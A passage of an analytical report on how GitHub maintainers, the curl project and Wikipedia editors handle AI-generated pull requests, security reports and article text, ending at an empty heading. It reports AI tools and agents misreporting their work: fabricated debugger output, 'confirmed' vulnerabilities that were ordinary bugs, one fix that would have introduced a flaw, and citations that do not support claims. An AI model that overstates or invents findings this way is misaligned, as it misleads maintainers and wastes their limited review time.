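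When maintainers did give reasons, they seldom pointed to a bug. They cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases, changes that made no sense to them in 122, changes with no apparent value in 92, and an incorrect fix in 64. In 117 cases the only explanation was that the work looked AI-generated. A pull request could have several reasons. Mostly, these maintainers were rejecting work that they considered unwanted or badly thought out. Half of the pull requests that they closed without merging were closed within about six and a half hours.

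Maintainers could not have recognized the flagged pull requests by their size. The typical one changed two files, the same number as in a 2014 study of 166,884 pull requests, which predates AI coding tools. Maintainers merged 85% of the pull requests in that study and under 1% of the flagged ones.

The share of slop that maintainers catch can't be calculated from this sample, because it leaves out whatever they failed to flag. It also leaves out projects that use other words for slop. The rate of false alarms is unknown too. Contributors protested in only 4.1% of cases, but someone whose honest first attempt is labeled "slop" may leave without protesting.

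### When an AI reviews the code

One response to too many pull requests is to have an AI review them first. In February 2025 GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests and suggests corrections, while a human still decides whether to merge. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) treated the tool's arrival as a natural experiment in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* They followed 689 maintainers who began using it and 1,902 who did not, across 3,937 repositories of mostly Python code, from March 2024 to February 2026. They compared how each group's activity changed from before to after, so that changes affecting everybody would cancel out.

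Human pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were merged slightly faster. At any given moment, an open one was 4.2% more likely to be merged than a pull request without a Copilot review, though this advantage shrank as changes got larger. For pull requests from automated accounts, the chance was 21.5% lower. Most of these accounts were older programs that follow fixed rules, for example to update a component when a new version appears, so this result is weak evidence about AI agents.

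Yet maintainers had more work after adopting the AI reviewer. They handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Together, that would mean roughly a quarter more comments, though Copilot may have written some of them. Contributors may have submitted more because they expected quick feedback. Human submissions jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. Human pull requests also became smaller, which may explain part of the gain in speed.

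The comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial because maintainers chose whether to use Copilot Reviewer and could choose which pull requests it reviewed. Those who expected more work may have been keener to adopt it. A faster merge is an improvement only if the code is at least as good, and Xu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly.

Agents were the only recorded reviewers of 22.7% of the pull requests in Duma and colleagues' data, but none of these studies measured how many errors an AI reviewer catches in an AI agent's code. An AI reviewer can probably catch many slips, such as a forgotten special case. It is less likely to help when the author and the reviewer run on the same or similar models and both misread what the project needs. An AI reviewer that starts from the author's description of the problem may also repeat a mistake in it. The quiz players in Gor and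 colleagues' study were misled most often when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, and a maintainer who sees that one agent has approved another's code is in much the same position.

Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain Apache DataFusion, sees this happening. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) writes that maintainers increasingly approve changes seemingly on the strength of an agent's approval alone, and that the quality of the code suffers. Lamb often sees AI-generated code that is correct in itself but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. (Lamb adds that human contributors do this too.)

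### Apache DataFusion and its limits

DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb thinks most of the new submissions came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human checking. He had felt that contributors deserved a careful review because the effort of writing code showed they cared about the project. That no longer worked when producing a pull request took much less effort than reading one.

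In June 2026, GitHub began letting maintainers limit how many pull requests a person without write access (permission to change the project directly) can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Anyone at the limit must close one or get one merged before opening another. Drafts do not count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. In August, GitHub began letting organisations set one limit for all their repositories.

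DataFusion and the mapping project MapServer both chose a limit of three. One MapServer maintainer supported that number with the words "your guess is as good as mine" in a discussion started by Rouault (2026), *Limit open pull requests from users without write access*.

DataFusion also asked agents not to open pull requests without meaningful human oversight, and maintainers became quicker to close those that lacked it. They used a script to identify unusually prolific authors, and closed pull requests when the author ignored comments or answered with what was clearly unedited AI output. Automated tests sometimes waited more than seven hours to start because there were so many submissions, so the project began running them on contributors' own GitHub allowances.

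That last change cut the wait to minutes. But on 1 December Lamb wrote that the number of open pull requests was still climbing and was unlikely to stop. It might have climbed faster without the limit, though there is no comparable project without one to check against.

A per-person limit on open pull requests can't do much when the number of people grows. With a limit of three, 100 new accounts can still have 300 pull requests open. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, the typical author had only one flagged pull request across all the repositories, so a limit of three would probably have stopped few authors. Such a limit is better suited to exceptions, such as the author with 52.

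Lamb also began reading changes that others had already approved and asking for more work before they were merged. Lamb repeatedly asked one author to read the code's long comments and rewrite them in their own words, and the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. In another case, more than 1,200 lines of changes became 191, which made the effect on the program's behaviour easy to see. In a third, different authors submitted a series of small patches to the same feature, and each patch introduced bugs that gave wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began a proper redesign. These are a maintainer's own examples and may not be typical, but they show a second human reader improving work that had already passed a review. The third case also needed someone who knew the history of that part of the program, because the patches were a problem mainly as a series.

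### Filtering by sender

In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb decides which pull requests to read first, when there isn't time to read them all, largely by who sent them. Lamb gives priority to people who use the software, earlier contributors, work that another contributor has approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Lamb used to put newcomers first, because the project needed more programmers and teaching people was an investment. But so many new submissions arrived that established contributors sometimes waited weeks for a review, and larger projects within DataFusion made less progress.

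A hypothetical example shows why it is tempting to read regular contributors' pull requests first. Suppose 50 pull requests are waiting and a maintainer has time to read ten. Five of the 50 come from regular contributors, and 90% of those are worth merging. The other 45 come from newcomers, and 20% of those are worth merging. Ten picked at random would include 2.7 good ones on average. Reading the regulars' five and then five from newcomers would yield an average of 5.5, about twice as many. But the maintainer would then read, on average, only one of the newcomers' nine worthwhile pull requests instead of 1.8.

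How much that matters depends on what a project wants from its newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors were 49% of all contributors but made only 1.7% of the recorded changes. A project that turned them all away would lose little code in the short run, but it would also lose contact with about half of its contributors, some of whom might have become maintainers. In another study they cite, about 30% of surveyed people whose work a project had not accepted said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged further contributions.

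Newcomers already seem to face a harder time. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. That could reflect worse submissions as well as more suspicious maintainers, and it doesn't show how many honest newcomers were affected. Lamb admits that the policy creates a "chicken-and-egg problem", since newcomers need accepted work to get attention and attention to get work accepted, but he expects motivated people to find a way.

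Filtering by sender also doesn't catch errors in the pull requests it lets through. Experienced contributors can submit faulty AI-written code too, and reviewers may check it less carefully. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 53% of respondents said trusting the author's reasoning was one of the ways they verified difficult human-written code. Some of the laboratory experiments suggest that reviewers become less careful when work is usually good. If so, a trusted sender's rare mistakes are among the most likely to get past them.

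Some projects take a less drastic approach and ask an existing contributor to vouch for a newcomer. Most of the reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed preferred to give suspicious submissions from newcomers special handling rather than close them automatically. They also put more weight on how the person behaved during the review than on the account's profile. Someone who explains the change, fixes a failed test and answers questions sensibly has shown some commitment, even with no track record. But agents can do much of this too. Lamb often gets replies to review comments within minutes, and many of them appear to be unedited AI output.

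## AI-written security reports at the curl project

Maintainers also have to check claims about software they have already released. curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and other software can do the same through its library, libcurl. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain it, and the project estimates about 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago and still leads its development. Most of the published numbers on its security reports come from his blog posts and weekly emails.

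### How the team checks a report

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl handles security reports. Anyone who suspects a security flaw reports it on HackerOne, a website for such reports, where at first only the sender and curl's security team can read it. The team had seven experienced maintainers in September 2025, and on average one of them replied within an hour. Several members then study the claim, run any code the sender supplied and ask questions, which can take a few hours to several days. They close most reports as mistaken and move ordinary bugs to the public bug tracker. If an attacker could exploit the flaw, they call it a vulnerability, grade its severity as low, medium, high or critical, fix it and publish an explanation. They also give it a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

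A false report takes far more of the team's time than the sender's. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total, while the sender may have done little more than type a prompt. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up their curl time for the week.

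The team can't dismiss such reports at a glance, because a false one can look just like a real one. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a report from May 2025 that claimed to reveal a new attack on HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. It included what looked like output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The curl function named in the report did not exist, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

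### Slop and the end of the rewards

From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting genuine vulnerabilities. Rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025, the bounty had paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities.

Stenberg estimates that about one report in six used to be genuine. In the first half of 2025 the team received about two reports a week, of which about 5% were genuine and about 20% were recognisably AI slop. Others were just as poor, and the team often suspected AI but couldn't be sure. By February 2026 Stenberg put the genuine share at one in 20 or 30.

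In May 2025 the project began asking every sender whether they had used AI, and instantly banning anyone who submitted slop. In the announcement, quoted by OSnews, Stenberg said the team had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help. Senders admitted to using AI in three or four reports, and then the admissions stopped. Anyone banned could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers people's reputation scores when a project rejects their reports, but that hardly matters to someone with a new account. Publicly shaming senders helped a little.

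The bug bounty closed on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The project moved its security reports to GitHub at the same time, which Stenberg called a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026). GitHub emailed whole reports, which is insecure, and the team could not talk privately within a report or label reports as slop. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

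The reports that followed were much better. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), 15–16% were genuine by late April, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg's weekly email of 18 April 2026 put the rate at one every 20 hours. In late May the team was still getting more than one a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026).

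### Why the reports improved

Ending the bounty may have deterred careless senders, the project may have got better at filtering them out, or AI tools may have got better at finding flaws. A rough calculation helps to separate these explanations. Suppose curl received 100 reports in part of 2025, five of them genuine. If ending the bounty had prevented 68 of the 95 bad reports and changed nothing else, five of the remaining 32 would have been genuine, or 15.6%. That matches the rate in April 2026, but the team would still have had only five vulnerabilities to fix.

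Instead, the number of reports doubled. If 15.5% of reports identify a vulnerability, 200 reports contain 31, about six times as many as before. Ending the rewards and improving the filtering can't explain the extra 26, because both only remove reports. The number of vulnerabilities curl published also rose. Stenberg said in his weekly email of 12 June 2026 that the project would publish more in the first half of the year than in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined.

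Better tools, and more people using them, are therefore the most likely explanation. The improvement also began before the bounty closed. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 17 October 2025 that the team had worked through 809 possible problems found by two AI code-analysis tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and that about 15% were real. That figure seems to include ordinary bugs. In his email of 13 December 2025, he reported that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. In an informal poll in April, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, which curl's own rules can't have caused in those projects.

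Ending the rewards may still have helped. Fewer reports arrived in February, but the project had changed websites at the same time, so it's hard to say which change was responsible. Stenberg wrote in an email of 12 February 2026 that some slop kept coming after the rewards ended. Brockmeier also describes an audience member at Stenberg's talk whose project had never paid for reports but had seen a 600% increase in them.

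The case for filtering is weaker. The slop in 2025 came through HackerOne, so curl's return to the platform is unlikely to have improved the reports by itself.

### Two batches of AI findings

Reports from the better tools still overstated what the tools had found. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its model Mythos because it was so good at finding security flaws. Somebody with access ran it on curl and sent the team a report, which Stenberg describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three were limitations already described in curl's documentation and one was an ordinary bug.

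The report also listed about twenty problems as ordinary bugs, with very few mistakes. Stenberg still concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, because he saw no sign that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools.

That conclusion soon looked out of date. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw found with the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a user's computer while curl was uploading a file to it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix it. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

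At the end of October a curl maintainer signed the project up for regular scans. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts, shown here beside those on the five Mythos findings:

| Team's verdict | Mythos, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
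| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong, with harmful advice | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

The scanner flagged something that needed fixing in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but its vulnerability label was correct in only 11%. The team also downgraded the one medium-severity finding to low. In the completely wrong finding, the scanner recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it reported, so anyone who applied the change without checking would have made curl less safe.

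The confirmation rate was low partly because the team had begun by November to treat far-fetched flaws as ordinary bugs, so the 11% isn't directly comparable with the 15–16% in April. But the scanner also labeled too many things as vulnerabilities. Stenberg says AI tools often find strange combinations of settings that make curl misbehave but that nobody is likely to use. A test program can prove that such a bug exists, but deciding whether it puts anyone at risk requires knowing how people use the software. Even experts change their minds about this. In April Stenberg confirmed one vulnerability and reclassified it as a bug the same day.

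Most of these verdicts are probably sound, since the maintainers know the code well and can often run a demonstration of the problem. But no independent experts judged the same findings, so nobody can calculate what share of the AI's errors the team caught, or how often it dismissed a real vulnerability. In the one outside check so far, a person whose report the team had rejected appealed to MITRE, an organisation that settles disputes about CVEs, and MITRE agreed with the team in June 2026. The published verdicts also don't show what one maintainer would have decided alone, so they can't show how much the others added.

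### When good reports are the problem

Better reports did not reduce the team's work. In the rough calculation above, the number of reports that were not vulnerabilities rose from 95 to 169, even though the share of genuine vulnerabilities tripled. Many of those 169 would have been useful, because about 43% of reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, but somebody still had to read the reports and fix the bugs. A genuine vulnerability takes even longer, because the team has to write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared, and agree on an advisory with the reporter.

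By late May Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on security reports. He had never worked so much, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He was also worried about his teammates. All the vulnerabilities found in recent years were of low or medium severity, but the team felt obliged to fix them. In his email of 5 June 2026, Stenberg said he had apologised to contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their proposed changes.

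Apache DataFusion limited how many pull requests each newcomer could have open, but curl went further and accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026) said in *curl summer of bliss* that even an emergency would have to wait until August unless a customer with a paid support contract reported it. The maintainers rested, worked on features they had neglected and reviewed some of the pending changes. Stenberg later said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The pause was also risky, because if a researcher without a support contract had found September's high-severity flaw in early July, the team might not have learned of it for a month.

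When reporting reopened on 3 August, the backlog the team had feared did not appear. In his email of 8 August 2026, Stenberg counted seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. The rate was still low a week later, although his email of 14 August 2026 mentions that the team banned a sender after an AI had badly misled him. But by 5 September, according to that week's email, the team had an "extensive queue", mostly from Aisle, and had stopped assessing reports for a few days to get a release out.

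### Checking in public

Since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, and only high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. Anyone can now comment on whether a flaw is a vulnerability, propose a fix or dispute the team's verdict. Stenberg had noticed that after each release, researchers used AI to look for mistakes in the latest fixes, and he hopes they will now do so before each release.

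Publishing a flaw before users have the fix gives attackers more time to exploit it. Stenberg accepts that risk for minor flaws because the maintainers are close to their limit. The project can't ignore these flaws, since the person who reported one could appeal and another organisation could then issue the CVE. Stenberg also asks people to start each report with a short explanation in their own words, because AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines.

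Stenberg doesn't expect the new process to reduce the work on each report, only to share it among more people. It may not even share the work, since curl's own maintainers reached the initial verdicts on all 45 findings in November. Stenberg spread the reports over several days to avoid overwhelming them. By 18 November, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and no one had yet looked at the 23 further problems that the scanner had classed as ordinary bugs. Stenberg wrote that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

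## AI-generated text on English Wikipedia

A false security report directly harms curl's users only if a maintainer acts on it, but a new sentence on Wikipedia normally appears in the article as soon as its author saves it, and volunteers review it afterwards. Some check lists of new pages and recent changes, and others watch articles on subjects they know. Almost anyone can correct or undo a change, and each article's public history records who added what. According to *Problem #2*, many newcomers first learn that reviewers exist when one sends them a message citing an unfamiliar rule.

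The main test is verifiability. As Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains, a claim should come with a source, and the source should contain the claim. (Wiki Education brings students and academics to Wikipedia as editors.) This lets a volunteer check a sentence about beetles without knowing the subject. But somebody still has to obtain the source and read it, and it may be a printed book, behind a paywall or in a foreign language.

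Few patrollers could do that for every sentence, so they have long used shortcuts. Sage Ross, chief technology officer of Wiki Education, told a panel recorded in its *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that editors used to judge contributors by whether their writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. AI-generated text usually meets both criteria. Lamb lost a similar shortcut at Apache DataFusion when a substantial pull request stopped being a sign that somebody had worked hard on it.

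### A shared list of warning signs

In December 2023, several editors on Wikipedia's Discord chat server noticed the same stock phrases in a number of odd articles. They founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that looks for AI-generated text and removes whatever breaks the site's rules. One of the founders, Ellia Lebleu, a doctoral student in AI at the French research institute Inria, described its work to the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2026. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026) summarises the interview. (AI agents wrote that summary and nobody at Le Fil IA read it before publication, so its details deserve some caution.)

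The group shares what it learns in Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, which any editor can use. In 2023 and early 2024 the signs were easy to spot, such as the phrase "stands as a testament" or an unnecessary concluding section. By 2025 they were more often structural, such as constant lists of three, which prove nothing on their own but are suspicious when several appear together. Editors also look at behaviour, since someone who posts five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes probably didn't write them by hand.

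Volunteers can search the whole encyclopedia for several signs at once. They then have to find the edit that added the text, because text older than ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is almost certainly human-written. Old text turns up in these searches "startlingly often", according to the group's manual, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*.

The manual also describes how editors often corrected errors in early AI text repeatedly without realising why there were so many. Patrol caught individual errors, but nobody thought to check the author's other articles. An editor who recognises that the text is AI-generated knows to check them. If the author has left suspect text in more articles than one volunteer can handle, the editor can post the case on a public noticeboard, where others will help.

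AI text is hard to recognise by its style. According to research cited in the manual, people who use language models heavily can tell whether an article is AI-generated about 90% of the time, while people who seldom use them do little better than guessing. The manual concludes that an expert who tags ten pages as AI-generated has probably accused one editor falsely.

Even an expert who is usually right could make many false accusations, because most new articles are still human-written. Suppose 15 of every 100 are AI-generated and an expert judges 90% of each kind correctly. The expert will flag 13.5 of the AI-generated articles and 8.5 of the human ones, so almost four in ten accusations will be false. Editors look for several signs before they tag a page, which should help, but a suspicion based on style still needs other evidence.

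### From suspicion to removal

The article on *Estola albosignata*, a species of beetle, is an example of that other evidence. It contained AI-written paragraphs with references in German and French, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. The sources existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

An editor following the manual would start from the odd phrasing, find the edit that added the paragraphs and confirm that it was recent enough to be AI-generated. The editor would then read the references, including the German source that many English-speaking readers would skip, because checking only that they exist would turn up nothing wrong here. The next step is to remove the unsupported sentences and, if little is left, reduce the article to a "stub" of a line or two that others can expand. After that, it makes sense to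 question the author and check their other recent edits.

Deleting a Wikipedia page usually takes a week of discussion. In August 2025, editors let administrators skip the discussion for pages that AI has obviously written and no human has reviewed, according to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Anyone may request such a deletion, but only administrators can carry it out.

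Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists some of the grounds for deletion, including leftover chatbot replies, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and references to papers that don't exist or are on a completely unrelated subject. 林 explains that editors must first rule out innocent explanations, such as a typing error or a dead link, and that a single bad reference is not enough to justify deletion. A high score from an AI detector is not enough either. The page's creator can object on its discussion page or appeal after the page is deleted.

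These grounds mostly catch work so careless that its author can't have read it. They are much less useful against a fluent article whose references are relevant but don't contain its claims.

### Wiki Education's audit

That second kind of article was more common when Wiki Education audited its own programmes, which bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. Ross ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged 178 of them (5.8%), none of them created before ChatGPT's release. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how about half of the organisation's staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles.

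The staff had expected invented references but found them in only about 12 of the articles (7%). More than two thirds (at least 119) failed verification, meaning the cited source was real and looked relevant but didn't contain the claim. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

Most of this text had seemed acceptable on a quick reading. Some of it may have been on Wikipedia for more than two years, so patrol had evidently let a fair amount through. The audit can't show what share of AI-generated text patrol catches, because it didn't count the text that other editors had already found and removed.

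Cleaning up the articles probably took far more time than writing them. Staff moved recent articles back to practice pages, cut others to stubs and proposed the worst for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors then cancelled several of those proposals, even though Wiki Education considered the articles entirely fabricated. Additional reviewers can evidently reverse good decisions as well as catch more errors.

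The audit's biggest weakness is that staff examined only the flagged articles. Nobody knows how many of the other 2,900 would have failed the same test, either because Pangram missed AI-generated text or because students sometimes cite badly without using AI. If 5% of them failed, that would be 145 articles, more than the roughly 119 that failed among the flagged ones. The staff also knew that a detector had flagged every article they read, which may have made them stricter. A better audit would mix flagged and unflagged articles without telling staff which were which.

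Still, ordinary carelessness doesn't easily explain articles in which almost every citation fails verification. The flag was probably a good guide to which articles were worth checking, even if it can't be used to estimate the total amount of unverifiable text.

### Using the detector as a prompt

Wiki Education now uses Pangram in that way. Since the second half of 2025, its software has run participants' edits through the detector almost as soon as they are made and sent an automatic email when it flags something. There were 1,406 alerts in those six months, but only 314 involved live articles. Most of the rest involved early exercises on participants' practice pages. Pangram sometimes misjudged bibliographies and outlines, which contain little continuous prose, so the organisation turned off the emails for those.

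Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the author to confirm each claim by quoting the paragraph it came from. If the author can do this, the text may return. This is a sensible way to reduce the review load, because the author should already have the sources and the reviewer no longer has to search them. An honest author whose text is wrongly flagged loses some time but can get the text back.

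The results look encouraging. Wiki Education had expected about 25% of its autumn 2025 participants to add AI-generated text to live articles, going by the earlier trend, and Pangram flagged only 5%. By the organisation's update six months after its report, the share of student work that Pangram flagged had dropped to just above 10%, from a peak in spring 2025. (The two percentages measure different things, the first counting people and the second their contributions.)

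The drop began in the term when the emails started, so the emails and training probably contributed to it. But students who know that software checks their work may also learn to disguise AI text. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to assess what Pangram misses, and mentions "humanizers", tools that reword AI text to get it past detectors. The organisation reports that its staff reverted "all problematic content" in late 2025, but this can only include the content they knew about.

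It is now introducing an exercise in which each student will take an article containing flagged text by an earlier participant and look for that text's claims in the cited source. Students will also check each other's work this way during peer review.

A claim can also match its source and still be false if the source is unreliable. LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reported in November that Wikipedia had found more than 30,000 references to French-language news sites whose content was largely AI-generated. The references led to 2,187 of the roughly 20,000 such sites that journalists at the French publication Next had identified. Editors are supposed to remove these sources, but few could recognise one from a single page. Next's list lets them identify such sites, much as the list of writing signs helps them identify AI-generated articles.

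### How much AI text arrives

Lebleu ran the same detector, Pangram, on new Wikipedia articles and drafts. It flagged about 20% as AI-generated in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. Lebleu considers these figures conservative minimums because Pangram flagged nothing in a test on material from before ChatGPT. The figures include drafts, many of which never become articles, so readers probably see a smaller share of AI-generated text.

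*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, an older study by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, also found a lower share. About 5% of roughly 3,000 articles created in August 2024 appeared to be AI-generated, according to *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. The study used different detectors and looked only at articles, so the difference does not show that the share quadrupled in a little over a year.

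It isn't clear why the share fell in early 2026. New rules may have discouraged AI use, or newer models may write in ways that Pangram does not yet detect. Wikipedia's general ban on AI-written text dates only from late March 2026, so any rules responsible were probably earlier ones. The same uncertainty applies to the fall in Wiki Education's figures. Checking the sources of a random sample of unflagged drafts every few months would be one way to settle the question. If the detector is missing more AI text than before, more of those drafts should fail verification.

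### The guideline of March 2026

An earlier guideline, dated 24 November 2025 and quoted by Willison (2025), prohibited only using language models to create new articles from scratch, so people could still add AI-generated paragraphs to existing ones. Over the following months, more and more of the cases that reached administrators involved AI, and editors struggled to keep up, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

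In early March, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told Adair that an agent can work around the clock and cause more disruption than any human editor, even one using AI (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

The community accepted the proposal on 20 March. Only two editors opposed it, while published counts of supporters range from 40 to 44. That is very few voters for a site of Wikipedia's size, and people who had spent months cleaning up AI text were probably the most likely to vote.

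Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may have a model suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions. The translator must know the original language well enough to check the result and must also check the original article's sources, according to heise. Editors tightened the first exception within a week, and the version quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allows only "basic copyedits".

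The guideline also warns that some people naturally write like a language model. Editors therefore need more evidence than style before they punish anyone, and should check whether the text complies with the content policies and look at the person's recent edits. On GitHub, by contrast, maintainers sometimes rejected a pull request with no explanation except that it looked AI-generated. The warning doesn't always prevent false accusations. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused over an article they had mostly written themselves, and failing to get redress from either Wikipedia's arbitration committee or the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. This is one side of the dispute, and nobody has counted how many similar disputes there are.

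A ban alone does not reduce the hours needed to check each suspect sentence. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content therefore lets editors undo a whole series of edits by an author with a history of AI use without reviewing them. They may do this only if the author is inactive, has been blocked for AI use, or has admitted it and agreed to the clean-up, or if editors at a noticeboard have reached a consensus. The edits must also fit the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated. Anyone can restore the text, but must first check it closely against its sources and take responsibility for it.

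Removing text without reading all of it is much faster, but some good work will be lost. In Wiki Education's audit, up to a third of the flagged articles did not fail verification. Good text is restored only if someone cares enough to check it, and nobody may do so for an obscure subject.

The Wikimedia Foundation is also trying to stop some of this text before it appears. 林 reports that since 24 September 2026, the English site's visual editor has by default shown a warning when someone pastes in text with hidden formatting from one of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. The person can still keep the text but has to answer a question about why. The warning is a simple reminder for people who don't know the rules, but anyone who strips out the formatting won't see it.

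### Paid translators and repeated warnings

A dispute over translations shows how editors deal with people who mean well but keep making errors. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people a monthly stipend to translate articles into other languages, using language models for most of the work. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reports that one OKA job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and mentioned an output of 5 to 20 articles a week. A translator working the full 40 hours at that pace would have two to eight hours per article, including any checking.

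Editors began to find claims in the translations that the cited sources didn't support. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French aristocrats, cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but Lebleu found nothing about the family on that page. To avoid picking only bad examples, Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list and found more errors, including paragraphs in an article on the 1879 French Senate election whose source was about something else. These articles were too few to establish an error rate, but they showed that the first case wasn't isolated.

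The editors did not ban OKA. A translator who receives four justified warnings within six months about claims that fail verification will be blocked without further warning if somebody finds another such claim. Editors may then delete that translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

How strict this threshold is depends on how much other editors check. A translator producing five articles a week would finish 130 in six months. If 10% of them contained an unsupported claim and other editors checked one article in 20, they would find fewer than one of the 13 bad articles on average. At 20 articles a week, they would find two or three out of 52. The translator would probably never reach five in either case. The threshold will mostly catch people whose errors are frequent or obvious, or whom other editors are already watching.

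OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, accepts that errors occur but says translators have no fixed quota and must check their work against the sources. He attributes the problem cases to individual translators who worked unusually fast. OKA has since added a second language model, which compares each finished translation with the original, and Zimmermann says early results suggest it catches many discrepancies. The comparison could well catch a swapped source or an added sentence, but it wouldn't catch a claim that was already unsupported in the original article, because the two versions would agree.

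Zimmermann also objects that the restrictions apply only to OKA's translators, and would prefer one standard for everybody. He has a point, since an unpaid volunteer who made the same errors would face no such fixed limit. But an organised project that publishes more than a thousand articles can take up a lot of other people's time.

### Grokipedia, where an AI reviews the edits

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model writes and maintains. Readers can't edit articles directly, but they can suggest changes through a form, and the model approves or rejects them. In the first months, a decision typically took about three minutes, far faster than most human review could be.

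Decisions on suggested edits to Grokipedia stopped around 24 April 2026, and xAI made no announcement. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit and found no decisions from the following three months. At that point, 13,002 suggestions were still waiting, including one to add the undisputed fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after the halt and found no changes to the text.

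The model had been approving about three quarters of factual corrections until the stoppage, so bad submissions don't explain it, though that rate doesn't show that the model was approving the right ones. The public log of past decisions had also become unreliable. After what looks like a mass rewrite in March, the site relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected, even though some of the changes were still in the articles.

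Some users noticed the halt and complained online, but they could do nothing about it because only xAI can approve changes. Wikipedia's patrollers are slow and miss a lot, but if one gives up, any other editor can still fix the article, and the public history shows what happened. An encyclopedia with AI reviewers could have the same advantage if readers could see and overrule the decisions, so the advantage has little to do with whether people or machines are better at spotting errors.

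### Is the ban worth it?

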